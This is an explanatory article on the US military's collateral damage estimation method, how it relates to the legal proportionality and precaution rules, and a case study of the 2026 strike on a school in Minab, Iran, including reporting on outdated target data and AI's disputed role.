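# Collateral Damage Estimation and the Judgment of Proportionality

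## The proportionality rule and what the estimate contributes to it

Collateral damage estimation is the practice of predicting how much an attack may harm civilians and civilian objects. US forces follow a written procedure, the joint collateral damage estimation methodology (CDM). Staff measure how far a weapon's effects reach, look for people and buildings within that distance, change the weapon or its settings to spare them and, if that fails, estimate the number of casualties. The result goes to a commander, who must answer the legal question of whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

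The answer comes partly from tables and arithmetic and partly from a person's judgment. How much comes from each matters because software and smaller staffs can take over arithmetic far more easily than judgment. This is a current issue in the United States. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and had developed an AI assistant to speed up work. Even a fast and accurate version of the procedure would not be enough, because the procedure settles only part of the commander's question.

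### The rule in the treaty and in US doctrine

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the proportionality rule in two places. Article 51(5)(b) classes as indiscriminate, and so forbids, an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, the people who plan and decide on attacks must refrain from launching an attack of this kind. Even after ordering an attack, they must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

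Because the rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, it judges an attack by what the attacker could reasonably foresee with the information available at the time. A strike is not unlawful merely because it kills more people than anyone had reason to expect, and a reckless strike does not become lawful because it happens to harm no civilians. The advantage must also be "concrete and direct", which rules out vague or remote hopes of benefit. The Protocol does not define "excessive", and it sets neither a ratio nor a maximum number of deaths.

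The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it is not a party. It still accepts proportionality as a principle of the law of war, and the Department of Defense explains its reading in a Law of War Manual. The department first published the manual in 2015 and last announced a revision, the third, in July 2023. In the manual, extracts of which appear in a university's *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), proportionality requires that even actions justified by military necessity "not be unreasonable or excessive". Military necessity permits whatever is needed to defeat the enemy and not prohibited by law, including some incidental harm to civilians, and proportionality limits that harm. A later chapter applies proportionality to attacks in terms close to the Protocol's.

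The manual has authority within the US forces. The U.S. Army tells soldiers and Marines that it takes precedence over their own field manual wherever the two conflict on a legal standard. But it presents a national view rather than an international consensus, and it acknowledges that principles are less specific than rules, so people may differ over how a principle applies to a given situation.

### Harm, advantage and excess

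The rule combines three separate judgments: how much civilian harm to expect, how much military advantage to expect, and whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

Expected harm is a forecast about physical events. It depends on the warhead, where it lands, what the nearby walls are made of and who is behind them. Much of this is uncertain, but testing, imagery and population data provide evidence about it, and someone can in principle check the forecast after the strike.

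Military advantage is also a forecast, but no table lists its value, which depends on what the target does for the enemy, how soon the enemy could replace it, and what the attacker's plan requires that week.

Whether expected civilian harm is excessive depends on the military advantage anticipated, so the same number of expected deaths can be acceptable in one attack and unlawful in another. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a publication of the French forces' joint doctrine centre, allows for a higher risk to the population where the military objective is undeniable. It treats significant civilian loss for a weak advantage as a breach of the principle, but offers no scale for the cases in between.

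The US estimate covers only expected harm. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the instruction that governed the procedure from December of that year, an analyst needs the target's location, outline and function, the weapon and its fuze, the distance to the nearest civilian structure and, at the last stage, the number of people likely to be present. None of these inputs measures the target's military value. With the same weapon, aimpoint and surroundings, the procedure gives the same radius and casualty figure for a bunker whether it holds a dozen conscripts or the enemy's most capable general, although the military advantage of the two strikes would be very different.

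The military purpose does enter the procedure at one point. When analysts look for a weapon that would cause less collateral damage, they may consider only weapons that would still accomplish the mission. At that stage they check whether a weapon meets this condition, but they do not weigh the mission against lives.

The estimate is incomplete even as a measure of harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's procedure excludes weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions of material such as stored ammunition, and passers-by whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. A commander who has good reason to think an ammunition store will explode must still count the resulting harm, because the legal test covers whatever the attacker can foresee, even if the procedure excludes it.

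They also warn analysts and commanders not to take the calculated values for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They treat the estimate as one input alongside operational objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that define when a force may fire) and the risk to friendly troops, any of which may outweigh it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not require an estimate for direct-fire weapons such as a tank's main gun, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 mm, reasoning that the danger to civilians comes from where the rounds fall and not from the warhead's explosive effect. Proportionality still applies to those weapons. Political leaders can also use the procedure to impose limits stricter than the law, for instance to respect a foreign partner's sensitivities, so a strike may fail the procedure's test even when the law would have allowed it.

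### The separate duty to take precautions

Proportionality is separate from the duty to take feasible precautions, though people often confuse the two. In its online casebook, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes the rule that incidental harm may not be excessive from the requirement that attackers take all feasible measures to spare civilians. Besides the proportionality test, Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

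A simple case shows the difference. Suppose an enemy command post stands next to an occupied house, and a large bomb on the post would probably kill two people in the house. A commander might reasonably judge that two deaths are not excessive for the destruction of the post. But if a smaller bomb would destroy the post and leave the house standing, and the force has one available, the commander must use it. Passing the proportionality test does not excuse harm that the attacker could practicably have avoided. Planners must also call off an attack if they have tried every weapon and angle of approach and the remaining harm is still excessive.

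The methodology serves the duties of both precaution and proportionality, though it arguably contributes more to precaution. The Joint Chiefs of Staff present its technical methods as a way to meet the requirement of feasible precautions, and three of its five levels consist of trying other weapons, fuzes and delivery methods. In principle, the casualty estimate given to the commander therefore reflects the harm that remains after the staff have tried those changes, which is the harm that belongs in the proportionality test.

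Precautions also require judgment, because someone has to decide what is feasible. Each restriction that protects civilians can increase other risks. A delayed fuze may weaken the effect on the target, and a prescribed direction of approach may take an aircraft over air defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a balance among risk to the mission, risk to the force and risk of collateral damage, in which the first two tend to rise as restrictions accumulate. The procedure makes these trade-offs visible to commanders, who then have to decide how much risk to accept.

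### Who makes the estimate, and in what order

Trained specialists make the formal estimate, usually in a joint, air or tactical operations centre. The 2015 instruction requires them to qualify through a course that meets the standards of the military's Joint Targeting School and to be certified for the command in which they serve. When a chance to strike may last only minutes, a forward observer, an aircrew or a controller who directs aircraft from the ground can make a quicker "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk, and they want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain.

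Analysts in the field look up collateral effects radii in tables produced by the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which the armed services' logistics commands run together. A collateral effects radius is the distance from a detonation within which the risk to civilians exceeds a set threshold, with an allowance for aiming and location error. The group derives the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. It also accredits the software that analysts may use to estimate how much intervening structures shield people.

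The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the whole procedure to five questions that someone must answer before an attack. In paraphrase:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects, human shields, or hazards such as a toxic plume within range of the effects of the preferred weapon?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, reduce the damage to them and still accomplish the mission?
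4. If not, how many civilian and noncombatant casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Are those effects excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement send the decision to a higher command?

The analysis has five levels, each using more detail about the weapon and the surroundings than the last. The result at each level is either low or high. At the first four levels, a low result generally means that no collateral object (a civilian or otherwise protected place or thing that the strike might affect) lies inside the hazard area, and the analysis can stop. If the result is high, the case moves to the next level.

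| Level | What the analyst does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Confirms that the target is identified and valid, then searches for collateral objects within a single radius that covers nearly every conventional US weapon. | 1 and 2 |
| 2. General analysis for precision-guided munitions | Repeats the search with a radius for guided weapons as a class, before anyone has chosen a warhead. | 3 |
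| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Applies the radius of a particular warhead, with its delivery system and fuze. | 3 |
| 4. Refined analysis | Assumes that civilians are indoors, generally requires the warhead to burst inside the target or below ground, and checks for blast damage to nearby buildings. | 3 |
| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure. | 4 |

No level of the estimation method corresponds to the fifth question. The first half of that question, whether the harm is excessive, is the legal test itself, and the commander judges it without a worksheet. The second half is who decides, and this depends partly on the casualty estimate, which is where the analyst's work ends. A high result at Level 5 means that the estimate exceeds the casualty cut-off value, a number above which the strike needs approval from higher up. A strike can be lawful even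 if it needs approval from a very senior official, and one within a junior commander's authority may still be excessive because the target is hardly worth attacking.

In most cases the estimate probably helps by making the legal question easy. If the result is low at Level 1, no known civilian object is near the target, so little harm is expected and almost any real military advantage will justify it. The question becomes hard in the cases that reach Level 5, where the estimate gives the commander a number for the expected harm but not for the military advantage.

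### Editions, and what is public

The procedure has changed several times, and the public can read only some versions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) replaced an August 2007 manual on estimating damage and casualties, merging it with a separate instruction on places that forces may not attack. The Joint Staff limited its distribution, but a copy became public under the Freedom of Information Act. Revisions followed in October 2012 and December 2015.

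The 2015 revision drew on experience from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State. Among other changes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff dropped an analysis of minimum target size from Level 2 and added a way to calculate what share of a large dual-use facility (one with both military and civilian uses) a strike would affect. They did not approve the text for public release at the time, but it is now on a Defense Department website. The tables of radii remain on a password-protected page of the Pentagon's secret network, so an outsider can follow the method but cannot reproduce an estimate.

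Defense Daily has described 3160.01C, the version that followed the 2015 instruction, as classified. Official documents also cite a 2021 edition, 3160.01D, whose text does not appear to be public. The 2015 instruction is therefore the latest that an outside reader can check, and any rule in it may have changed since.

France published its own version in 2014. CICDE describes it as fully interoperable with the method that US and NATO forces use, with the same five levels, and presents it as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". On this account, an estimate helps decision-makers weigh harm against advantage and identifies the level of command that may authorise the strike, but it does not itself authorise or prohibit fire. But CICDE also warns that an authority who fails to follow the procedure, intentionally or not, could face severe military or criminal penalties.

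## Identifying the target and the civilians and buildings around it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call Level 1 "the most important and complex step" of the methodology, since every later level depends on what staff learn then about the target and its surroundings. For example, an analyst at Level 3 measures the distance from an aimpoint to the nearest civilian building, which is useful only if somebody at Level 1 found that building and recognised it as civilian.

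### The eight checks

In the 2015 edition, Level 1 has eight steps. Some involve looking up a value or database record, and some involve measuring on an image, but most involve judging what a place is for.

| Step | Kind of work | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Positive identification | Judgment from observation and sensor data | Without it, the process stops |
| 2. Target outline | Measurement of location and edges; judgment about the function of each part | Fixes the line from which analysts measure the hazard area |
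| 3. Validity under the rules of engagement | Judgment against written orders and the law | Without it, the process stops |
| 4. Dual use | Judgment | A dual-use target requires a casualty estimate |
| 5. Hazard area | Lookup of one radius, then measurement | Sets the area to search |
| 6. Collateral objects and human shields | Lookup in the no-strike list, then judgment from imagery | Anything found makes the result high and leads to Level 2 |
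| 7. Toxic plume | Judgment about function, then computer modelling | May require a casualty estimate |
| 8. Wider health or environmental hazard | Judgment, then specialist analysis | May require a casualty estimate |

Positive identification means establishing from a target's observed characteristics that it is what the force believes it to be. The evidence can be visual, electronic or, for a person, biometric. Staff identify the target once during target development and again before the attack. The analyst who prepares the estimate only confirms that someone else has made the identification, so a confident but mistaken identification can pass this check.

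For the second step, the analyst needs an image with the target's edges marked and a description of what each part of the target does. The edges matter because the analyst searches outward from them for civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also intend this step to keep forces from attacking protected places inside a military installation. In the third step, the analyst confirms that the target is a valid military one under the law of war, the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement.

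The last two steps deal with harm that can spread well beyond the blast. Sources of a toxic plume include refineries and nuclear plants, but also less obvious sites such as fertiliser stores, drug factories and paper mills. If the target itself is the hazard, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, must model the plume, and the analyst adds its casualty figure to the estimate. If the hazard is only near the target, the analyst first tries to keep the weapon's effects away from it. If this works, no casualty estimate is needed, but the commander must still be warned that a stray weapon could hit the site.

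The eighth step applies the same logic to floods, uncontrollable fires and lasting damage to health or the environment. Military medical intelligence staff or the Naval Oceanographic Office, which assesses flooding from dams and raised canals, supply the analysis. Either kind of hazard may require a decision by a higher authority, even when the rest of the estimate is low.

### How a place gets onto the no-strike list

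The no-strike list is the register of protected places and other entities that forces may not attack unless their status changes. The commander responsible for US forces in a region approves the list for that region. Staff first search the Modernized Integrated Database, a national store of military intelligence in which each facility has a numerical code for its function. Code 49610, for example, covers non-military primary and secondary schools. Government agencies, allies and other outside parties can then nominate places that the database lacks.

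The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supervises the entries and looks for errors, such as a city centre's coordinates instead of the building's, or a wrong function code. A command may immediately list an unverified place that seems to be at risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want protected places located as accurately as military targets, partly because software plots them on the map and a misplaced school would give a false distance from the target.

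They divide protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity:

- **Category I**, the more sensitive, covers embassies, religious and cultural sites, international and aid organisations, medical facilities, schools, refugee camps, prisons, dams, sites that could release toxic material, and facilities that support human space flight.
- **Category II** covers housing, meeting places such as markets and stadiums, public utilities, and places that process or store food for civilians.

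The codes required on every list come mainly from Category I. Ordinary homes may therefore be missing from a list even though the law protects the people in them. At the sixth step, analysts must also search the imagery for unlisted civilian objects.

A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, as when fighters store weapons in a school. The regional commander or a delegate must normally approve the change. Staff then add a second database record with a "hostile" code and move the place from the no-strike list to a target list. Forces can skip this paperwork when troops are taking fire from the place, or when intelligence confirms its military use and the strike cannot wait. If after 12 months the place shows no sign of returning to civilian use, the command should work with intelligence staff to remove the original, protected record from the database.

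The reverse case, in which a military building becomes a clinic or a school, gets less attention. It is added to the list only if someone notices the change and nominates the building. Until then, the database still records the building as military, and a search for protected function codes will not find it.

### The age of the imagery

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commands to ensure before a strike that the imagery behind an estimate is no more than 90 days old. The commander of the joint force, or a formally designated representative, may extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign that the collateral objects in the area have changed. This condition is a little circular, because new imagery is one of the main ways to learn that something has changed.

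An analyst who cannot get imagery less than 90 days old must present the additional risk to the commander, who can accept it and proceed. The limit applies only to the images used for the estimate. According to a footnote, it does not set a schedule for updating intelligence databases or the marked-up graphics. An analyst can therefore comply with the limit while using a week-old photograph and a database record that nobody has reviewed for ten years.

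### Default rules for uncertain cases

Much of Level 1 concerns people and places whose status is unclear, and the default rules mostly lean towards protection.

A target facility is dual-use if it provides both military and civilian goods or services, such as a power station that supplies a base and a town, or if civilians staff or operate it. The casualty estimate treats everyone inside a dual-use facility as a civilian unless there is more specific intelligence. Commanders must determine a facility's main function from current intelligence and decide whether it has lost its protection. If they conclude that a former civilian building now serves only the military, it is not dual-use, and the estimate no longer treats everyone inside as a civilian by default.

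Human shields are civilians whose presence around a target hinders an attack on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class voluntary shields as direct participants in hostilities who have given up their protection. People the enemy has forced or tricked into being there remain protected. Willingness is hard to judge from the air, so analysts study the daily routine of the place, which the military calls its pattern of life. If they still cannot tell, they must treat the shields as protected. Since the 2015 revision, however, the casualty estimate has needed to include only those protected shields who would still be harmed if the attacker used a different weapon or method.

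Buildings get a similar benefit of the doubt. An analyst may ignore a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a house without a roof, not because it is small. A school or clinic on a military base is also presumed to have a civilian function unless someone confirms otherwise, and staff must map it as a separate facility with its own outline and code.

These defaults help only when someone is in doubt. An analyst who believes a building is a barracks has no reason to apply the rule for schools on bases.

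### Why a correct calculation cannot repair a wrong target

In a footnote to the first of the five questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". They attribute this to operational feedback but give no figures. If they are right, most incidents start with a target identification that the analyst accepts from other people and does not redo.

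Suppose a building holds 100 pupils but the database lists it as a barracks. This error removes all 100 from the estimate, because Levels 2 to 4 cover civilian objects around the target, and Level 5 counts civilians inside it only if the target is dual-use or someone knows they are there. The casualty estimate may well be low even if every measurement and calculation behind it is correct. By comparison, a modest error in a weapon's effects radius might wrongly include or exclude a house at the edge of the hazard area.

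Better weapons data would not help, and the search for a less harmful weapon could make things worse for the pupils, because it aims to concentrate the effects on the target. An accurate missile with a delayed fuze bursts inside the building, which spares the neighbours but is more dangerous to anyone in the classrooms.

Mistaking a civilian building for a barracks also affects the legal analysis. A commander who believes the building is a barracks expects no civilian deaths inside it, so the attack seems to pass the proportionality test easily. The important legal question is then whether the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target, as the duty of precaution requires.

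### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts range from about 150 to 175. The research group Airwars has recorded the names and ages of the dead, who include more than 100 schoolchildren.

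The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter. It was walled off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite imagery that Amnesty International analysed and Livingstone cited. The Reuters investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, republished by The Business Standard, found that by 2026 the school had a website and years of online activity.

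Reuters also found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school and nearby buildings, and identified at least one of the weapons as an American Tomahawk cruise missile. This pattern looks more like a planned attack on a compound, with the school treated as one of its buildings, than a stray missile.

#### The target data

Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026) summarised reports that the US military's preliminary investigation had also found US forces responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had reportedly generated the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data. President Trump had suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but Reuters noted that no US official had offered evidence for this.

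Officials described these findings to reporters, but the Pentagon has not published them or any collateral damage estimate for the strike. Still, the preliminary finding, the satellite images and the pattern of explosions support one another, and outdated target data is the best-supported explanation.

An error of this kind could pass through all of Level 1. If the database still described the school as part of the base, the analyst would have received a confirmed identification and an outline that included the school. The base was presumably a valid target under the rules of engagement. The record would not have suggested civilian use, so the dual-use check would not have required a casualty estimate. If the school had no entry of its own on the no-strike list, a check against the list would have found nothing. The analyst would then have searched for civilians around the outline but not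 inside it, where the children were.

Comparing old and recent satellite pictures might have exposed the mistake. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, satellite pictures revealed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school at the site. Without a comparison, anyone who checked the target against old data would probably have taken the whole site for a military one. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested one.

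In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that a US commander had called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The wall in Amnesty's images is hard to reconcile with that description. But under the 2015 rules, the school would have been a protected place on either side of the wall unless someone had confirmed that it served a military purpose. It is harder to establish whether the officers broke a rule in force in 2026, because the later editions of the procedure are not public.

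#### Ignored warnings and the role of AI

Other claims have less evidence behind them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN in July that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If the sources are right, some of the people involved knew the data might be wrong, which would make a failure to check it much harder to excuse. Human Rights Watch had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The school's website and the visible changes to the site support that view, since checking either would have taken little effort.

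The role of AI is less certain. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether staff had used AI to identify the school as a target, including the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about AI. Investigators examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper also reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

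Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed these findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was one of four factors.

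The two accounts are compatible. People could have left the wrong record in the database, and the speed of the software could have left analysts no time to question it. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because it is later and comes from people involved in the review, but it does not settle whether software proposed the school as a target or passed on a record that already described it as military.

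The Pentagon's report might answer that question. A White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the department would release it in full, according to Amnesty International (2026). Lawmakers say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and the command has held it since, according to a CNN story published by Egypt Independent (2026). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that the report had been nearly finished for months by October, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It does not appear to have been published since.

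## Drawing the effects radius and changing the weapon to reduce it

Once an analyst has a confirmed target and a map of the civilian objects around it, Levels 1 to 4 mostly involve comparing the collateral effects radius with the distance from the target to the nearest collateral object. If the radius is no longer than that distance, the result is low. If it is longer, the analyst looks for a weapon or fuze with a shorter radius.

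Anyone with a map and the tables could make the comparison, but it is harder to understand what the radius allows for and what an attacker loses by reducing it.

### What the radius includes

The effects radius combines the reach of the warhead's most dangerous effect with an allowance for the weapon missing its target. For cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) also include the radius of the scatter.

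The analyst draws the hazard area by measuring this radius outward from the target. Around a single aimpoint, the area is a circle. For a building or a base, the analyst can measure from the outline instead. For a barracks 200 m long and 50 m wide, a 100 m radius covers about 3 hectares measured from one aimpoint, but about 9 hectares measured from the walls. For artillery, the analyst can measure from the edge of the pattern in which the gunners plan to land their shells.

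When an aircraft releases a weapon at a moving vehicle, nobody knows exactly how far the vehicle will be from civilian objects at detonation. Analysts can therefore draw the effects radius around each civilian object along the vehicle's likely route instead of around the target. The collateral damage estimate is low only where the road runs outside all of these areas. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want some caution added for the vehicle's speed and the weapon's time of flight.

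The allowance for missing covers two kinds of error. Delivery error is the distance between the aimpoint and the place where the weapon lands. Target location error is the distance between the target's recorded coordinates and its true position. The tables use the 90 percent value of each: 90 percent of weapons should land within the delivery error (CE90) of the aimpoint, and the true target should lie within the location error (TLE90) of the coordinates 90 percent of the time. The total error (TE90) is the root sum square of the two:

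TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If the delivery error is 6 m and the location error is 8 m (both invented figures), their squares are 36 and 64, which add up to 100, so the total error is 10 m. This is less than their sum of 14 m because the two errors are seldom both large and in the same direction. The formula is exact if the errors are independent and each scatters in a bell curve equally in all directions. It is less accurate for unguided bombs, which tend to land long or short of the target more than to either side. Even when everything works, about one weapon in ten will miss by more than the total error.

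The EU handles location error differently in the European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016), which adapts NATO's version of the method. Planners generally assume that the target's location is perfectly accurate, but if they know the size of the location error, they treat the target as a circle with that error as its radius. In the example, this would move the edge of the hazard area outward by the full 8 m. This is more cautious than the US formula, but it would count the error twice if the national table already included it.

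The US tables are somewhat conservative. The published values are rounded up, and the radius for each guided warhead assumes the least accurate guidance system that can be fitted to it. An analyst therefore needs to know only the warhead to look up the radius, which is a little too long for more accurate weapons. Other assumptions can make the published radius too short. For instance, the tables assume rolling ground and soft soil, and the actual radius can be significantly longer on flat, open terrain.

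### How much risk the edge of the area allows

A warhead's effects fade gradually with distance, so the radius depends on how much risk is acceptable at its edge. At Levels 1 to 3, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground would have a less than 10 percent chance of serious injury. This notional person wears a summer-weight uniform. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a serious injury as one that incapacitates a person and requires treatment at a medical facility. The main danger at these levels is usually fragments of the warhead's casing.

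A low result therefore still leaves some risk. Someone standing just outside the hazard area could be seriously wounded, although the allowance for error should make this less likely when the weapon lands where it should. A slide in *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a Joint Staff briefing, shows "NO" for casualties at Levels 1 to 4. This is a fair summary of what planners expect, but the threshold allows for some casualties.

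Level 4 uses a different measure, based on blast damage to nearby buildings, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff word the rule in two ways. Their overview limits fractional structural damage to less than 1 percent, which roughly means that the blast may damage less than a hundredth of a building. Their detailed instructions for Level 4 instead call for a less than 1 percent probability of fractional damage. These rules could produce different radii, and the public text does not specify which one the makers of the tables used.

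Level 4 still concerns injury to people, but the method uses structural damage as a stand-in because it assumes that civilians indoors are hurt mainly by collapsing or flying parts of the building. The stand-in is imperfect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by blast, although operations have shown it to be a significant hazard.

Analysts can use physics to calculate where the risk of injury is 10 percent, but choosing 10 percent as the threshold is a decision about acceptable risk. CICDE states that the defence staff set this percentage for French forces, and that it may be 0.1, 1 or 10 and can differ between theatres of operations.

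### Levels 1 to 4

Each level after the first allows a shorter radius if the force accepts a restriction on how it attacks. A low estimate holds only if the force follows the restrictions it is based on.

#### Level 1: almost any weapon

A low result at Level 1 permits nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory and places no restrictions on tactics. Because the single radius has to cover the most dangerous of these weapons, many targets rated high at Level 1 would pose little risk to civilians if the force used a smaller weapon.

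#### Level 2: any guided weapon

Level 2 has two radii for guided weapons, one for single-warhead weapons and one for cluster weapons. Each is generally the longest radius for its type in the Level 3 table, so a low result permits almost any guided weapon of that type. The weapon must now be guided, which slightly raises the risk to the mission.

The analyst can measure the effects radius from the target's outline or from each aimpoint. The outline is useful early in planning, before anyone has chosen the exact points of impact. If this gives a high estimate, the analyst can measure again from the aimpoints, which are usually further from whatever surrounds the target.

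Unguided bombs and artillery skip this level because the 2015 revision dropped the minimum target size test that used to apply to them. The European External Action Service retains such a test, which compares the target's size with the weapon's delivery error, because many rounds will land outside a target that is smaller than their usual scatter.

#### Level 3: a particular warhead and fuze

At Level 3 the analyst chooses a warhead. The table for guided weapons gives two radii for many warheads. The "unmitigated" radius is for a warhead that bursts on the surface or in the air, where its fragments can fly freely. The "mitigated" radius is for a warhead with a delay fuze, which explodes only after going underground or entering a building. The soil or walls absorb most of the fragments, and the main danger outside comes from earth and rubble thrown up by the explosion.

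The mitigated radius applies only if the warhead is completely buried or inside a substantial structure, meaning one with thick walls and few openings. A moving vehicle does not qualify. A low result permits a guided weapon carrying the chosen warhead or one with a shorter radius. If the analyst used the mitigated radius, the strike must use the delay fuze, because the estimate does not cover the same bomb set to explode on contact.

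More conditions apply to unguided weapons. The radius for an unguided bomb depends on the aircraft that drops it, and this level has no delay-fuze option for such bombs. For artillery, the radius depends on the gun, shell, fuze and range, and on whether the gunners rely on calculation or on an observer who corrects their fire. Corrected fire has a much larger location error and needs marking or adjusting rounds, which the procedure does not account for individually. If unguided bombs or artillery give a high result, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise seriously considering the use of guided weapons only.

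In two situations, Level 3 leads to a Level 5 casualty estimate even if Level 4 might have given a low result for nearby buildings. The first is when a collateral object outdoors, such as a cemetery or a camp of canvas tents, lies inside the Level 3 hazard area. The Level 4 radius is based on damage to buildings, so it cannot be used to rule out harm to people outside them. The analyst still completes Level 4 for any buildings in the area, because it may help in choosing the weapon. The second is when the attack needs a surface or air burst to destroy the target. A high Level 3 result then leads straight to Level 5 unless the warhead has a special exemption.

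#### Level 4: people indoors and a buried warhead

At Level 4 the analyst assumes that civilians are inside buildings, which give them some protection from fragments, depending on the walls and windows. The Joint Chiefs of Staff justify the assumption by arguing that nobody can accurately predict where passers-by will be. But at Level 5 the analyst must count people whose presence is predictable, such as a crowd at a football match.

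Bombs and missiles from aircraft must now generally explode inside the target or completely below ground. This contains most of the fragments, so blast becomes the main danger, and the radius depends on how well each neighbouring building resists it. The nearest building usually determines the result, but a flimsy house 50 m away may be in more danger than a concrete building at 35 m. The analyst can apply the weakest building's radius to all of them, which is cautious, or draw a separate area for each, which takes longer.

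Identifying the type of construction takes time and good intelligence. An analyst who cannot identify it can use the table's average radius for an "unknown" structure, but that radius could be too short for an unusually weak building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the table's values already allow for some mistakes of this kind, and they tell analysts to look for a reasonable match before choosing "unknown".

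A low result for a guided weapon permits a delay fuze on either a specific warhead or one with a shorter radius. Cluster weapons and rocket-assisted shells have no Level 4 radius, so they cannot be used at this level. Unguided bombs and ordinary artillery can still be used, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff highly discourage them and would allow them only when guided weapons are unavailable.

A large target may have several aimpoints with different results. The target takes the most restrictive result. If three aimpoints are rated 2 Low, 3 Low and 4 Low, the target is 4 Low.

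### Five ways to reduce the harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognise five mitigation techniques. Some are built into the levels, while others depend on the layout of the target and its surroundings. None reduces every effect of a weapon.

| Technique | What it can reduce | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay fuze | Fragments, blast, heat | Throws up debris and may weaken the effect on the target |
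| Air burst | Blast, debris, penetration, effects of delivery error | Increases the danger to people outdoors |
| Delivery heading | Fragments, effects of delivery error | May expose the aircraft to air defences |
| Shielding | Fragments, blast, debris, heat | Needs something solid in the right place |
| Aimpoint offset | Fragments, blast, debris | May weaken the effect on the target |

A delay fuze is the most important of these for guided weapons, since it gives the shorter radius at Level 3 and is normally compulsory at Level 4. It suits a bunker or a solid building better than a target spread across open ground, where a buried explosion may leave much of the target intact. Artillery shells cannot use it this way because none has a fuze that lets the shell bury itself completely.

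An air burst does nearly the opposite. A proximity fuze sets off the warhead above the ground, which weakens the blast against buildings and keeps the warhead from breaking through a roof, but spreads the fragments in the pattern most dangerous to anyone in the open. At Level 4 the Joint Chiefs of Staff highly recommend air bursts for artillery, because shells often miss and a shell that pierced a roof could kill the people sheltering under it. This makes sense if civilians are indoors, but an air burst could be the worst choice available if the street is full of people.

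The delivery heading is the direction from which the weapon arrives. In tests, most of the lethal effects occurred in the half-circle ahead of the warhead, so a weapon travelling away from a school endangers it less than one travelling towards it. For unguided bombs, planners can also choose a heading on which a bomb that falls long or short will land away from civilians. An analyst who recommends a heading should offer a window of at least 30 degrees. The recommendation is optional for guided weapons but required when an aircraft drops several unguided bombs together.

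A heading that looks good on a map may be impossible once the aircraft arrives, for instance because it crosses an air-defence site. The danger to the school has not changed, so the crew cannot ignore the problem. Depending on the orders in force, the crew may give up the recommended heading, choose another weapon, attack by other means or abort.

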